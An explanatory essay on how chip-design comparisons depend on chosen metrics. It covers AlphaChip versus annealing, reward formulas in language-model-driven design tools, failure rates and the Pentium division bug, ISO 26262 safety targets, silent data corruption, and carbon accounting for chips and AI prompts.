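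Whether annealing or AlphaChip did better depends on the measure. Annealing had the better proxy cost in six of nine cases and shorter finished wires in seven, but AlphaChip had the better total negative slack in most of the nine. Annealing used far less computation. On BlackParrot, it ran for 11 hours on one server, while the pre-trained AlphaChip ran for 64 hours on eight graphics processors and five additional servers.

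Cheng and colleagues also tested the one circuit that Google has made public in its own 7-nanometre process. Annealing scored 0.750 and AlphaChip 0.761, and both beat the 0.787 that Google had published. These results are good evidence that the critics trained AlphaChip properly, but weaker evidence that annealing makes better chips. Google's files lack the timing information for a full layout, so the comparison relies on estimated wirelength and on the proxy cost, which the same researchers found to be a poor guide to timing.

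Two further points favour Google. Cheng and Kahng helped to write RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed to have beaten, so they have an interest in the result. They also set out to test the 2021 method and left out a newer option that combines it with another placer. Google says that it has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. Neither the data nor the code was fully available in November 2025, so outsiders couldn't check how those layouts compare with the alternatives. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the original claims by then. On public circuits, the evidence is against the claim that the method matches experts on every main measure. Outsiders can't tell whether it does so on Google's own chips until the company releases more data.

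### Language models as designers

More recent systems use large language models to adjust a design tool's settings or to rewrite the circuit's code. Many of them use the power, timing and area that a design tool reports, so they rely less on distant proxies such as wirelength. Their developers still have to define what counts as an improvement.

*CROP* (Pan, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025), from Duke University and Synopsys, describes a system that chooses 31 settings of a Synopsys tool. One language model summarises the circuit, and the system looks up the settings that worked best on the most similar earlier design. A second model then proposes settings, the tool tries them, and the results go into the next prompt. On a processor called Target Core, the system reached 120 milliwatts after 75 attempts. The best of three conventional search methods reached 133 milliwatts.

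Pan and colleagues chose power as the goal after comparing the measures on two processors and concluding that it was "an appropriate priority". Layouts with low power also had small areas, which is a good factual reason for not scoring area separately. But power was only weakly related to timing, so a search for low power would not reliably find fast designs too. On Target Core, the design with the lowest power had 3.88 ns of total negative slack, compared with 2.54 ns for the designs with the best timing. The researchers state this openly, but only near the end of the paper, whereas the power saving appears in the abstract.

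Other teams multiply the three measures together. In Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Alpha-RTL*, a language model rewrites a circuit's code and goes on training while it works on that one circuit. The system first checks that the code compiles and then simulates it. If the circuit passes, design tools estimate its area, delay and power. The reward is

reward = 0.1 × syntax + 1 × function + 10 × (reference product / new product)

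where each product is area × delay × power. The weight of 10 might suggest that efficiency matters ten times as much as a working circuit. In fact a circuit that fails the simulation never reaches the last stage and scores at most 0.1, while any circuit that passes scores at least 1.1. Passing the simulation therefore works as a strict requirement, whatever the weights seem to imply.

Zhou and colleagues state the product clearly, but they took it from RTLLM v2.0, a benchmark of 49 design tasks. Using a benchmark's score lets them compare their results with those of rival systems, but it also means that the benchmark's makers set the trade-off for everyone who uses it. Their method reduced the product by 65 percent on average, against 26 percent for the best published rival.

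How much speed counts in the product of power, delay and area depends on how the tool calculates power, even though multiplying appears to treat the three measures equally. Running the same circuit at half the clock speed doubles the delay and halves the switching power, which leaves the product unchanged. If the tool calculates each design's power at that design's own top speed, the product is area × energy per cycle, and speed has no separate weight. Of the four equal-sized designs A to D, the slowest, C, would then score best. If the tool uses the same clock for every design, power is proportional to energy per cycle, so the tool ranks designs by area × energy per cycle × delay, and B scores best.

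Measures can also drop out of the score for practical reasons. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on part of an industrial processor, the XuanTie C910, without collecting power figures. They scored it by area × delay and reported a 59 percent reduction. A rewrite that halved this product but tripled the power would count as a success by that score. On a few of the benchmark's circuits, the timing tool reported a delay of 0 ps, which reduced the score to area alone, a limitation the researchers disclose. This happened without anyone deciding that speed and power were unimportant for those circuits.

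Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues (2027), in *ARES*, use almost the same figure of merit. They divide each of the three measures by its value for the original design and multiply the results, so the original scores 1 and lower is better. Their system keeps an edit if it lowers this score, and they write that an edit that trades one measure for another is "judged on its net effect". For example, the system would keep an edit that raised power by 30 percent, cut delay by 25 percent and left area unchanged, since 1.3 × 0.75 is 0.975, even though the owner of a battery-powered device might well want to undo it.

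Cuyckens and colleagues set the trade-off between power, speed and area, and they print the formula. The user decides only how much money to spend on the language model. The researchers report that cost separately from the figure of merit, so readers can judge whether a better circuit is worth a larger bill, but the formula fixes how much power counts. They also note that some rival systems, including Dr. RTL, omit power from their goals. In their test on one circuit, ARES scored 0.731 and Dr. RTL 0.771, but a measure that includes power may put a system designed around area and timing at a disadvantage.

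*Retrieve, Schedule, Reflect* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the user set priorities in ordinary language. The system improves a chip whose wires are already in place. At each step, one language model uses the user's request, the latest reports and a library of expert strategies to choose whether to work on timing, power or area next. Another model turns that choice into a command for the design tool. When progress stalls, the system starts again from the original layout and analyses the earlier attempts that no other attempt dominated. At the end, it returns the design that best fits the request.

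The researchers also wrote a standard request for their main tests, which puts timing first as a strict requirement, followed by reductions in power and area. They justify this order by common practice and by the risk that late signals will make a chip fail. This reasoning is sound if the clock speed is fixed. If the owner could accept a slightly slower clock, the request rules out a trade-off she might prefer, because no saving in power can make up for even one late signal.

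A request in plain language is easier to write than an exponent, and people who would never choose a value for n can say what they want. But if a user asks for "much lower power with a small loss of speed", she has chosen only to trade speed for lower power, and the language model has to determine whether 2 percent or 10 percent is small. Another engineer can recalculate the ARES score by hand and dispute its exponents, but to check what counted as "small", she would have to work out how the model interpreted the word. A user who cares about the difference can put the number in her request.

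## How much failure is acceptable

An engineer who asks a design tool for more speed or less power rarely specifies how often the chip may give a wrong answer. The tool's figures still depend on an assumed error rate, because no manufacturer can make every chip work correctly in all conditions forever. Accepting a slightly higher rate usually allows a faster clock or a lower voltage. Two teams can therefore honestly report different figures for the same circuit because one was more cautious.

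Engineers usually measure failure rates in failures in time, or FIT, the number of failures in a billion device-hours. A chip at 100 FIT fails on average once in 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years. Someone who owns one such chip can ignore that, but a company that runs 100,000 of them will see a failure about every 100 hours.

### Safety margins

Chips from the same factory differ a little in speed, so a design team has to leave some slack when it sets the clock speed. Suppose the delay of a design's slowest path follows a bell curve across chips, with a mean of 900 picoseconds and a standard deviation of 30 picoseconds.

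| Clock period | Clock speed | Chips that are too slow |
|---|---|---|
| 1,020 ps | 980 MHz | 0.03 in 1,000 |
| 990 ps | 1,010 MHz | 1.3 in 1,000 |
| 960 ps | 1,042 MHz | 23 in 1,000 |

The boldest team can advertise a clock 6 percent faster than the most cautious one, but about 700 times as many of its chips will miss the advertised speed. The factory can catch many of these by testing each chip, and sell them as a slower model. But the margin also has to cover changes after the sale. Transistors slow down as they age, and the supply voltage dips briefly when many switch at once. If the margin is too small to cover these changes, the chip fails while the customer is using it.

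Voltage margins work the same way. A team that runs a chip at 0.95 volts instead of 1.00 saves nearly 10 percent of the switching power but leaves less room for a dip in the supply voltage.

Memory needs a different kind of protection, because a stray particle can flip a stored bit even in a chip with no defects. Error-correcting memory commonly stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct any single flipped bit in the group and detect any two. This requires an eighth more memory cells, plus some energy for the checking. The same chip without check bits therefore ranks above the protected one, unless the comparison includes reliability as a fourth measure.

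### When to stop testing

Before sending a design to the factory, a team has to decide that it has tested enough. It can't try every input, since a circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs. If N randomly chosen tests turn up no error, the team can be 95 percent confident that the error rate on such inputs is below about 3/N. Ruling out an error rate of one in 9 billion divisions with that confidence takes about 27 billion tests without a failure.

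The team still has to decide whether a failure rate of one in 9 billion is low enough and whether 95 percent confidence is enough. Both decisions depend on how bad a mistake in either direction would be (philosophers of science call this inductive risk). The team also has to guess whether the numbers customers use will resemble random ones.

Testing each manufactured chip takes up chip area as well as time. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), about 2.7 percent of the transistors in Intel's 386 processor were there only for testing. They left 48 percent of the transistor sites untested, and Intel covered those with test programs that ran for almost 800,000 clock cycles.

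### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided numbers twice as fast as its predecessor, the 486. It calculated two binary digits of the answer at each step instead of one, using a table of 2,048 entries to choose them. Five of the entries held a 0 instead of a 2. A division that used one of these entries gave a slightly wrong answer, with no warning.

Gwennap's December 1994 analysis, *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, gives a simple test. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should return 4,195,835, but a faulty Pentium returns 4,195,579.

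The Pentium had a circuit for testing the table it used for division. The circuit stepped through the entries and combined them into a checksum, which gave 99.99 percent certainty that the table held the values Intel intended, but those values were wrong. Intel blamed a script that had failed to copy five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* reconstructs the table from the transistors under a microscope. It finds 16 missing entries, 11 of which the division method never reaches, and traces them to a mathematical mistake.

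The table takes up 112 rows of circuitry in the faulty chip and 74 in the corrected one, so Intel hadn't traded accuracy for area. Its difficult choices were how long to test and what to do about the chips it had already sold.

Intel's testers found the fault by mid-1994, and the company quietly corrected the design. In October, Nicely, a professor of number theory, noticed that three Pentiums gave the wrong value for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. He told others, and within weeks the bug was in the newspapers.

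### One error in 27,000 years, or in 24 days

Intel estimated that an average spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years, assuming 1,000 divisions a day and one error in 9 billion divisions. Those assumptions give 9 million days, or about 24,600 years, but the difference hardly matters here.

IBM Research (1994) estimated that a spreadsheet user would encounter an error every 24 days on average. It assumed that a spreadsheet performs about 5,000 divisions a second while recalculating and that a user recalculates for 15 minutes a day, which makes about 4.2 million divisions a day. It put the error rate at one in 100 million divisions.

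Each company changed two assumptions at once. Combining them in all four ways shows how much each contributes:

| Divisions per day | One error in 9 billion (Intel) | One error in 100 million (IBM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Intel) | 24,600 years | 274 years |
| 4.2 million (IBM) | 5.9 years | 24 days |

The error rates differ by a factor of 90 and the numbers of divisions by a factor of 4,200. The dispute was therefore mostly about how many divisions a customer performs rather than how often the chip gets one wrong.

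The smaller disagreement, about the error rate, came from different assumptions about what numbers people divide. Intel treated every pattern of bits as equally likely. IBM pointed out that the dangerous divisors have a long run of ones in binary, and that ordinary arithmetic produces such numbers more often than chance would. For example, 3 is harmless, but a computer that works out 4.1 − 1.1 gets a very slightly different number, which is dangerous. In IBM's experiments with simple decimal numbers, between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000 results were dangerous divisors. IBM settled on 1 in 1,000, assumed that 1 in 100,000 numerators would then trigger the error, and multiplied the two. Vaughan Pratt, who studied the bug at Stanford University, said that Intel assumed random data, while he and IBM assumed random programs.

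Gwennap thought IBM's rate was an extreme upper bound, since most numbers in real work are whole numbers, which can't cause the error directly. The 4.2 million divisions were harder to defend. A spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates, and a division that was right the first time will be right again. A user would need a spreadsheet with millions of changing numbers to perform 4.2 million different divisions. Gwennap considered Intel's figure perhaps a bit long but reasonable.

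Both companies had money at stake, since IBM sold competing processors and Intel would have to pay for replacements. But these were questions of fact, and anybody could have settled them fairly well by recording the divisions that real spreadsheets performed. IBM's figure looks much weaker than Intel's.

### The user who stands for everyone

Better data on spreadsheets would not have settled whether a spreadsheet user should represent all Pentium owners. Someone who only wrote letters would never use the faulty divider. Gwennap estimated that engineering programs could perform up to 100 million divisions a day. Even at Intel's rate of one error in 9 billion divisions, that could produce an error about every three months. A mathematician who ran 9 billion divisions a day would get about one wrong answer a day. Gwennap advised mathematicians to stop using the faulty chips for such work and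 to treat their earlier results as suspect.

Intel's figure could be right for the average user and still be useless to these people. Choosing a typical user here is much like choosing the programs in a benchmark, but a bad choice of user may leave somebody with a wrong answer she doesn't know about, rather than a slower computer.

Intel also compared the bug with other faults. By Gwennap's figures, a Pentium would wear out after about 200 years on average, 8 megabytes of memory would fail about every 700 years even with error correction, and a typical Windows program probably crashed every few days. For a computer that is always on, the wear rate is about 570 FIT. Intel's estimate for the bug is less than 5 FIT, and IBM's is about 1.7 million. If Intel was right, users were much less likely to encounter the bug than any of these other faults.

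However, a FIT rate counts every failure equally. Most of those other failures stop the computer, so the owner knows something has gone wrong, but after a bad division she carries on with the wrong number. Someone designing a bridge could reasonably accept a hundred crashes to avoid one unnoticed error, while someone playing a video game could reasonably accept a hundred unnoticed errors to avoid one crash.

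### Whether to replace the chips

At first Intel wanted customers to explain why they needed an accurate divider, and it tried to talk those who couldn't out of a replacement. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. A week later Intel offered a new chip to every owner, and the recall cost it $475 million.

Even if both companies had agreed on one error in 274 years, Intel could still have argued that replacing millions of chips was a waste, and a customer could still have answered that she had paid for a processor that divides correctly. Gwennap had estimated that a complete recall would cost more than $1 billion, at $250 for each of 4 to 5 million chips. Whether that is too much depends partly on who is entitled to accept the risk, the company that made the mistake or the person who will get the wrong answer. *Intel's Handling of Bug Is Real Problem*, an editorial in Microprocessor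 Report, which also published Gwennap's analysis, argued that users might have trusted Intel's estimate if Intel had been open about the bug from the start.

New software could also avoid the error by giving up some speed. It could check each divisor and, if that divisor could trigger the error, multiply both numbers by 7/8 before dividing, which avoids the faulty entries without changing the answer. Gwennap put the slowdown at less than 5 percent, so a Pentium's speed depended partly on whether its owner insisted on correct division.

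### Permitted failures in cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, because they can't wait for complaints to learn how much failure people will accept. The standard links the hardware's permitted failure rate to the harm a failure could do.

Analysts begin with a hazard, such as a car braking by itself on a motorway. They rate its severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability (how likely the driver or somebody else is to prevent the harm). They then use a table to convert the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

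Part 5 of the standard, from ISO (2018), gives targets for random hardware failures that would let the hazard occur. Texas Instruments (2020), which sells chips to carmakers, lists the same targets in FIT:

| Safety level | Failures per hour of operation | FIT |
|---|---|---|
| D | fewer than 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| C | fewer than 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| B | fewer than 1 in 10 million | 100 |

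If a million cars each run for 400 hours a year, a system at the limit for level D will fail dangerously about four times a year across all the cars. At the limit for level C, it will fail about 40 times. Not every failure ends in a crash, but the standard permits some crashes.

ISO writes that the targets are useful for comparing new designs with existing ones but have no "absolute significance". A risk is "sufficiently low" if it is comparable to the risk from systems already in use and known to be safe. A company can replace the figures in the table with field data from a similar design that it trusts. The 10 FIT target therefore largely reflects the failure rates the industry already tolerated.

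The rules are also somewhat flexible. Several systems in a car may cause the same hazard, and ISO allows each of up to ten such systems to fail at the full target rate. Ten systems at 10 FIT each add up to 100 FIT, or 40 dangerous failures a year in the example instead of four.

Calculating the failure rate requires guesses about people as well as chips. A fault is more dangerous the longer it goes unrepaired, so ISO gives the example of assuming that drivers make 20 trips after an amber warning light before getting the fault repaired, and one trip after a red light. The parts' failure rates come from industry handbooks, returned products or, if necessary, expert judgment. ISO warns that the result can vary significantly.

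A company can also improve one of the standard's other scores without making anything safer. The single-point fault metric is roughly the share of the hardware's failure rate that is harmless or covered by some protection, and the suggested target for level D is 99 percent. A design with 100 FIT in total, of which 3 FIT are dangerous and unprotected, scores 97 percent. If the company adds 200 FIT of harmless parts, the same 3 FIT become 1 percent of the total, and the design reaches the target with every dangerous fault still in place. ISO tells reviewers to look for unnecessary parts that skew the metric in this way.

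### Who sets the level

The three ratings can matter more than the targets because they determine which target applies. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) examined the standard's first edition for the American road safety agency. It includes a case involving adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. A driver leaves the motorway on a tight bend with the system on. The radar can't detect cars far enough round the bend, so the car may run into the one ahead.

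This hazard gets the highest rating for severity. But drivers aren't often in that situation, and the standard's examples treat the loss of a driver-assistance system as easy to control. Together these ratings give QM, which sets no failure target for a potentially fatal crash. The same hazard might be rated higher in another situation, and the highest result applies. Still, Van Eikema Hommes could not see what evidence supported the controllability rating, and noted that pilots have had trouble sharing control with automatic systems.

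Van Eikema Hommes regards rating hazards by severity alone as the most conservative approach when good data on exposure and controllability are lacking. This would put more systems under strict targets and might make cars more expensive, although some in the industry expect large production runs to absorb the cost. More driver testing would show how often drivers brake in time, but it wouldn't determine how much a buyer should pay to protect those who don't.

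ISO 26262 is a voluntary industry standard, adapted from an older one for electronic systems in general. Before it was published, the National Academies, which advise the American government, described it as a guide for carmakers and their suppliers, with the draft "being decided by ballot". These companies know the most about how the parts fail, and they also pay for extra protection. Pedestrians bear part of the risk but have no say in the targets unless someone on a committee represents them.

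The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Van Eikema Hommes complained that the first edition didn't further define "unreasonable". FAME's online glossary of automated driving, in its entry *Unreasonable risk* (2025), takes a definition from the 2018 edition, under which a risk is unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". So although the standard contains many failure rates, its own definition of safety depends on a moral judgment.

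The targets also cover only random failures, such as a transistor that wears out. The Pentium bug was a design mistake present in every chip, so it wouldn't have counted towards the 10 FIT even at IBM's rate. To prevent design errors, the standard sets rules about how companies work, since a mistake that hasn't been found yet has no known failure rate.

### Errors that nobody notices

An individual chip can also miscalculate when others of the same model get the right answer. If nothing crashes and no check catches the error, engineers call it silent data corruption. In 2021, teams at Google and Meta described processors in their own data centres that had passed the factory's tests and appeared to work normally but got certain calculations wrong.

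Silent errors are a bigger problem for a data centre than for a household because a data centre has far more chips. Suppose a chip produces silent errors at a rate of 10 FIT. The owner of a single chip will almost certainly never have one. A company that trains an AI model on 100,000 of these chips can expect one about every six weeks, and at 1,000 FIT one every ten hours. The chips regularly combine their results during training, so a wrong number from one can spread to the rest. Many of these errors will be too small to matter, but when one does disrupt a training run, an engineer may spend days looking for a fault in her program.

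The company can run important calculations twice and compare the answers, which roughly halves the useful speed of its machines. It can also take machines out of service now and then for testing. Spending 1 percent of machine time on testing reduces throughput by about 1 percent and still misses faults that appear only at certain temperatures or with certain data.

A chip maker that trims its design margins or shortens its tests can offer a faster or cheaper chip, and the gain appears in the published figures. The resulting silent errors harm the customer, or people who rely on the customer's results without knowing about the chip. People don't complain about errors they haven't noticed, so the maker has less reason to restore the margins than if the chips crashed.

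### Speed and security

A processor can also have security flaws that its speed figure doesn't show. For years buyers compared processors that gained speed by starting work before it was certain to be needed. In January 2018 researchers made public Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of security flaws related to this technique, which could expose one program's private data to another. Makers of processors and operating systems added defences, some of which slowed the machines down. The slowdown varied widely, and tended to be largest for programs that constantly call on the operating system and small for programs that mostly calculate.

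The defences can change a ranking if they slow some chips more than others. If chip P finishes 103 jobs in the time chip Q finishes 100, and the defences slow P by 8 percent and Q by 2 percent, then P will finish about 95 jobs in that time and Q will finish 98. The original measurements were accurate, but they compared the chips without a protection that most owners turned out to want.

A laboratory that runs only its own programs on an isolated computer might sensibly switch the defences off to keep the speed. A company that rents out the same computer to strangers has to leave them on, because its customers' data would otherwise be at risk. P is therefore the faster chip for the laboratory, and Q is the faster chip for the rental company.

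### Reliability as a specification

Many engineers would not be troubled by this. They could say that a reliability target is part of the specification, like the clock speed. The customer asks for 10 FIT, error-correcting memory and a given set of defences, and the team finds the best power, performance and area within those limits. Once the target is written down, whether a design meets it is a question of fact.

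This reply is mostly right. Writing down the failure target lets others see the assumption and object to it, which is far better than hiding it in a timing margin. But even on this reply, the target came from outside the measurements. The resulting figures are the best for someone who accepts 10 FIT, and someone who would accept 100, or only 1, might get a different chip.

Reliability is also harder to check than clock speed. An engineer can measure the clock speed of a finished chip in minutes. To show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that the chip fails at less than 10 FIT, she needs about 300 million device-hours without a failure. That would take 10,000 chips nearly three and a half years, and the maker may have stopped selling the chip by then. Companies therefore test chips at high temperature and voltage to make them age faster, and use a model to estimate how long they would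 last in normal use. The "10 FIT" a buyer sees beside the clock speed is thus a prediction, while the clock speed is a measurement. Many published comparisons of power, performance and area give no failure rate.

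## Which costs and environmental effects are counted

Two chip designs can have the same power, performance and area (PPA) even if the factory uses twice as much electricity and water to make one of them. An engineer who looks only at PPA would treat them as equal. Over the past few years, chip makers and researchers have added cost to the comparison, and then environmental harm. Each time, someone has had to decide whose costs or harm to include and how far back to trace them.

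### From PPA to PPACE

In a typical PPA claim, the contract chip maker TSMC told investors that its 3-nanometre process would offer 30 percent lower power at the same performance, 15 percent more performance at the same power, and 70 percent greater density (SemiWiki, 2021). A customer cannot work out a chip's cost from these figures. Area is a good guide to cost only while the price of a wafer stays about the same. If a new process halves a chip's area but more than doubles the price of a wafer, the smaller chip costs more. As wafers became more expensive, TSMC, the Belgian research centre imec and others added cost to the list, which became PPAC.

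Cost depends on the factory as well as the design. Semiconductor Engineering's *Adding Cost, Cycle Time, And Carbon Footprint To PPA Design Targets*, an article that promotes a Synopsys product, notes that the same process may cost dramatically more in one factory than in another.

In December 2020, researchers at imec presented PPACE, with an E for environment. *DTCO including Sustainability* (Garcia Bardon, Wuytens and colleagues, 2020) analyses the steps of making a wafer and estimates the electricity and ultrapure water used and the greenhouse gases emitted. According to imec's summary, making a wafer of 2-nanometre chips takes 3.46 times as much electricity and 2.3 times as much water as making a wafer of 28-nanometre chips, and causes 2.5 times the greenhouse gas emissions. Per transistor, all three figures fall, but they level off at 3 and 2 nanometres. The figures per transistor are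 more relevant if companies use smaller transistors to make the same chips on less silicon, and the figures per wafer are more relevant if they fill the same area with more transistors.

Those figures were forecasts, since nobody was selling 2-nanometre chips in 2020. They also depended on how factories operate. The researchers assumed that factories destroy 95 percent of the nitrogen trifluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas, that they use to clean equipment. Newer systems destroy 99 percent, which cuts the amount that escapes to a fifth. Tech Design Forums' *Sustainability work puts numbers on chipmaking production at IEDM* reports that later, more comprehensive analyses at imec gave lower emissions figures than earlier predictions.

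Design teams that worked to PPA left all this to other people. Factory managers had to find the water and electricity, and the gases harmed people who had no part in the design. Ragnarsson, in *The Environmental Footprint of Logic CMOS Technologies*, says that even teams that considered cost had "largely ignored" the environment. Many teams could not have considered it, because companies that design chips without owning a factory had no access to the data. The E, for environment, is still not standard. Tyler (2025), in *Sustainability moves upstream delivering greener semiconductor design*, describes imec as "now proposing" to add it, five years after the first presentation.

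### Estimating a chip's carbon

Embodied carbon is the greenhouse gas emitted in making a device, and operational carbon is the greenhouse gas emitted in generating the electricity it uses. Gupta, Elgamal and colleagues (2022), in *ACT*, give a formula for the embodied carbon of a processor:

embodied carbon = area × (electricity × carbon intensity + gases + materials) / yield

Electricity, gases and materials are measured per square centimetre of silicon. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of the factory's electricity. Dividing by the yield spreads the emissions from faulty chips over the working ones.

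*CORDOBA* (Elgamal, Carmean and colleagues, 2025) lists values for the processor in a virtual-reality headset. The factory uses 2.15 kWh per square centimetre, at 0.82 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh. Gases add 0.3 kg and materials 0.5 kg, for a total of 2.56 kg per square centimetre. A chip of one square centimetre therefore has 2.6 kg of embodied carbon at a yield of 98 percent and 5.1 kg at 50 percent. If the factory's electricity causes only 0.03 kg per kWh, the lowest value that Gupta and colleagues consider, the figure at 98 percent yield is 0.9 kg. Measuring the chip would not reveal these differences, because it would be identical in each case.

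The total also depends on how far back in the chip's production the estimate goes. Gupta and colleagues leave out the emissions from building factories and their machines, and describe their result as a lower bound. *ECO-CHIP* (2023) adds the emissions from designing the chip, and *Toward Lifelong-Sustainable Electronic-Photonic AI Systems via Extreme Efficiency, Reconfigurability, and Robustness* (2025) also counts the silicon wasted at the wafer's round edge.

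Data are often poor or old. An official assessment of the Fairphone 3, a mobile phone, based its estimates for memory and storage on a 50-nanometre process, although the actual parts used 14- and 10-nanometre processes. Gupta and colleagues calculated 17 kg of embodied carbon for the chips in an iPhone 11 from the individual parts, but 23 kg when they applied the average share that comes from chips to Apple's total for the phone.

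In *Architecture Carbon Tool v3*, Lee, Lewis and colleagues (2026) use the current version of their tool to estimate that making a Dell server's chips in Japan instead of Taiwan would cut the chips' manufacturing emissions by 23 percent. The cut would be 33 percent in South Korea and 39 percent in the United States. These estimates are probably too high, because the tool scales each part's whole footprint by the carbon intensity of the local electricity, but moving a factory doesn't change the gases it releases or the materials it buys. With the values from *CORDOBA*, electricity causes 69 percent of the emissions, so a 39 percent cleaner grid would cut the total by 27 percent. Lee and colleagues say the tool is for rough comparisons early in a design and unsuitable for audits.

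### Two chips over three years and six

Suppose chips X and Y do the same work without pause, on electricity that causes 0.5 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied carbon | 150 kg | 50 kg |
| Power | 10 W | 15 W |
| Total after three years | 281 kg | 247 kg |
| Total after six years | 413 kg | 444 kg |

Y has lower total emissions over three years, but X does over six. Their totals are equal after about four years and seven months, when X has saved enough electricity to make up for its extra 100 kg of embodied carbon. If generating the electricity emits only 0.1 kg per kWh, this takes almost 23 years, so Y has lower total emissions over any realistic lifetime.

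The power figures are measurements, and they apply only to owners whose programs resemble those in the test. Embodied carbon has already been emitted, but a buyer usually has only an estimate of it. Anyone can look up last year's carbon intensity, while the figure for the next six years is a forecast. The chip's lifetime is a forecast if the owner runs it until it fails, and a choice if she replaces her machines on a schedule. Counting a kilogram emitted today the same as one emitted in six years is also a choice, and it affects the comparison because X's extra 100 kg are emitted before anyone switches the chip on.

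The right total also depends on the decision she faces. If she already owns both chips and needs only one for a job, she should use X, because it draws less power and the embodied carbon of both has already been emitted. In *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy*, Bashir, Gohil and colleagues (2024) question the use of life-cycle metrics to decide which existing machine should run a job.

Cleaner electricity can also weaken the case for specialised circuits. A graphics processor in a phone can run AI programs on less energy than the main processor, but it requires extra silicon. Gupta and colleagues estimate that, on average American electricity, the graphics processor must be in use more than 5 percent of the time for its energy savings to offset its embodied carbon. On solar power, it would have to be in use about 35 percent of the time, far more than is usual in phones.

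### Combining carbon with speed

Total carbon takes no account of how long the work takes. Elgamal and colleagues therefore multiply it by delay, much as engineers multiply energy by delay. They compare six invented chips, each with 3 kg of embodied carbon, that perform the same number of tasks over their lifetimes. Three of the six show how the choice of measure affects the result:

| | 0.02 GHz chip | 0.8 GHz chip | 1.6 GHz chip |
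|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 5 s | 0.125 s | 0.0625 s |
| Energy per task | 0.19 J | 0.4 J | 1 J |
| Total carbon | 5,108 g | 7,438 g | 14,096 g |
| Energy × delay | 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| Total carbon × delay | 25,541 | 930 | 881 |

The slowest chip has the lowest total carbon, the 0.8 GHz chip has the lowest energy × delay, and the 1.6 GHz chip has the lowest total carbon × delay.

Elgamal and colleagues argue that designers should derive the metric from the application instead of from "preconceived notions" about the value of carbon and speed. They show that total carbon × delay correctly ranks chips for someone who has a fixed carbon budget and wants to complete as many tasks per second as possible. The mathematics is sound, but somebody has to decide whether this is the right goal. For example, Elgamal and colleagues say that the designer of a heart-rate monitor may want to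 save energy regardless of speed.

The result is also sensitive to the estimate of embodied carbon. If each chip's embodied carbon were below 2,220 g instead of 3,000 g, the 0.8 GHz chip would have the lowest total carbon × delay. That threshold is 26 percent below 3,000 g, and the two iPhone estimates differ by the same percentage.

Uncertain data don't always prevent a decision. If nobody knows how clean the electricity will be, an engineer can calculate energy × delay and embodied carbon × delay separately. A design that does worse than another on both can't have the lowest total carbon × delay, however clean the grid is. Elgamal and colleagues ruled out five of seven designs this way.

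Automated design tools produce different chips when their score includes carbon. *CarbonPATH* (2026) describes a program that combines several small chips into an AI system. Adding carbon to the program's score cut embodied carbon by a factor of 1.9 to 3.16, depending on the priorities used. Without carbon in the score, the program sometimes did better on other measures.

### Who gets credit for clean electricity

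Lieven Eeckhout designed *FOCAL* (2024), a simple model with adjustable parameters, to cope with uncertain carbon data. Designers who use it still need to know roughly how embodied carbon compares with operational carbon, and researchers give different answers. Eeckhout writes in *Towards sustainable computer systems* that embodied carbon is, or will soon be, the larger of the two. Gupta and colleagues report that manufacturing causes 79 percent of an iPhone 11's emissions and use causes 17 percent. But a chip in a data centre may work around the clock, unlike a phone, which does little most of the day. Schneider, Xu and colleagues found in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) that operation causes 70 to 90 percent of the emissions of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, over six years.

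Much of that range comes from accounting. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the data centre. The market-based method also gives a company credit for clean electricity it buys elsewhere, even if the power comes from another part of the continent or at another time of day. A stricter method requires a company to match its use with clean electricity hour by hour on the local grid. For the TPU v6e, which has 692 kg of embodied carbon per chip, the results with Google's 2023 electricity are:

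| Method | Emissions per kWh | Operational carbon over six years | Embodied share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-based | 135 g | 2,141 kg | 24% |
| Hourly matching | 212 g | 3,305 kg | 17% |
| Location-based | 366 g | 5,759 kg | 11% |

Metered electricity use is the same in all three cases. Whether Google deserves the credit depends partly on the factual question of whether its contracts lead somebody to build clean power stations that would not otherwise exist. Schneider and colleagues say that Google usually signs long-term contracts for new supply, while some companies rely heavily on certificates unconnected with the electricity they use. The researchers regard hourly matching as more accurate, although it makes Google's emissions look higher.

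The choice of method can affect a design. Suppose an engineer could cut the v6e's electricity use by 30 percent, but only by doubling its embodied carbon. Total emissions would fall by 16 percent under the location-based method, so she should make the change, but they would rise by about 2 percent under the market-based method.

The five TPUs in the study, however, rank the same under the market-based and location-based methods, with the v6e having the lowest emissions per calculation. Each chip has lower embodied and operational carbon per calculation than the next in the ranking, so the balance between the two doesn't affect the order.

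### What counts as part of a prompt

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that a median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). They also give a figure of 0.10 Wh, based on a narrower method closer to earlier studies. People could easily take the difference to be the equipment around the AI chips, but it has two causes:

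| What the figure includes | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 Wh |
| AI chips in all data centres | 0.14 Wh |
| … and ordinary processors and memory | 0.20 Wh |
| … and idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.22 Wh |
| … and cooling and other overheads | 0.24 Wh |

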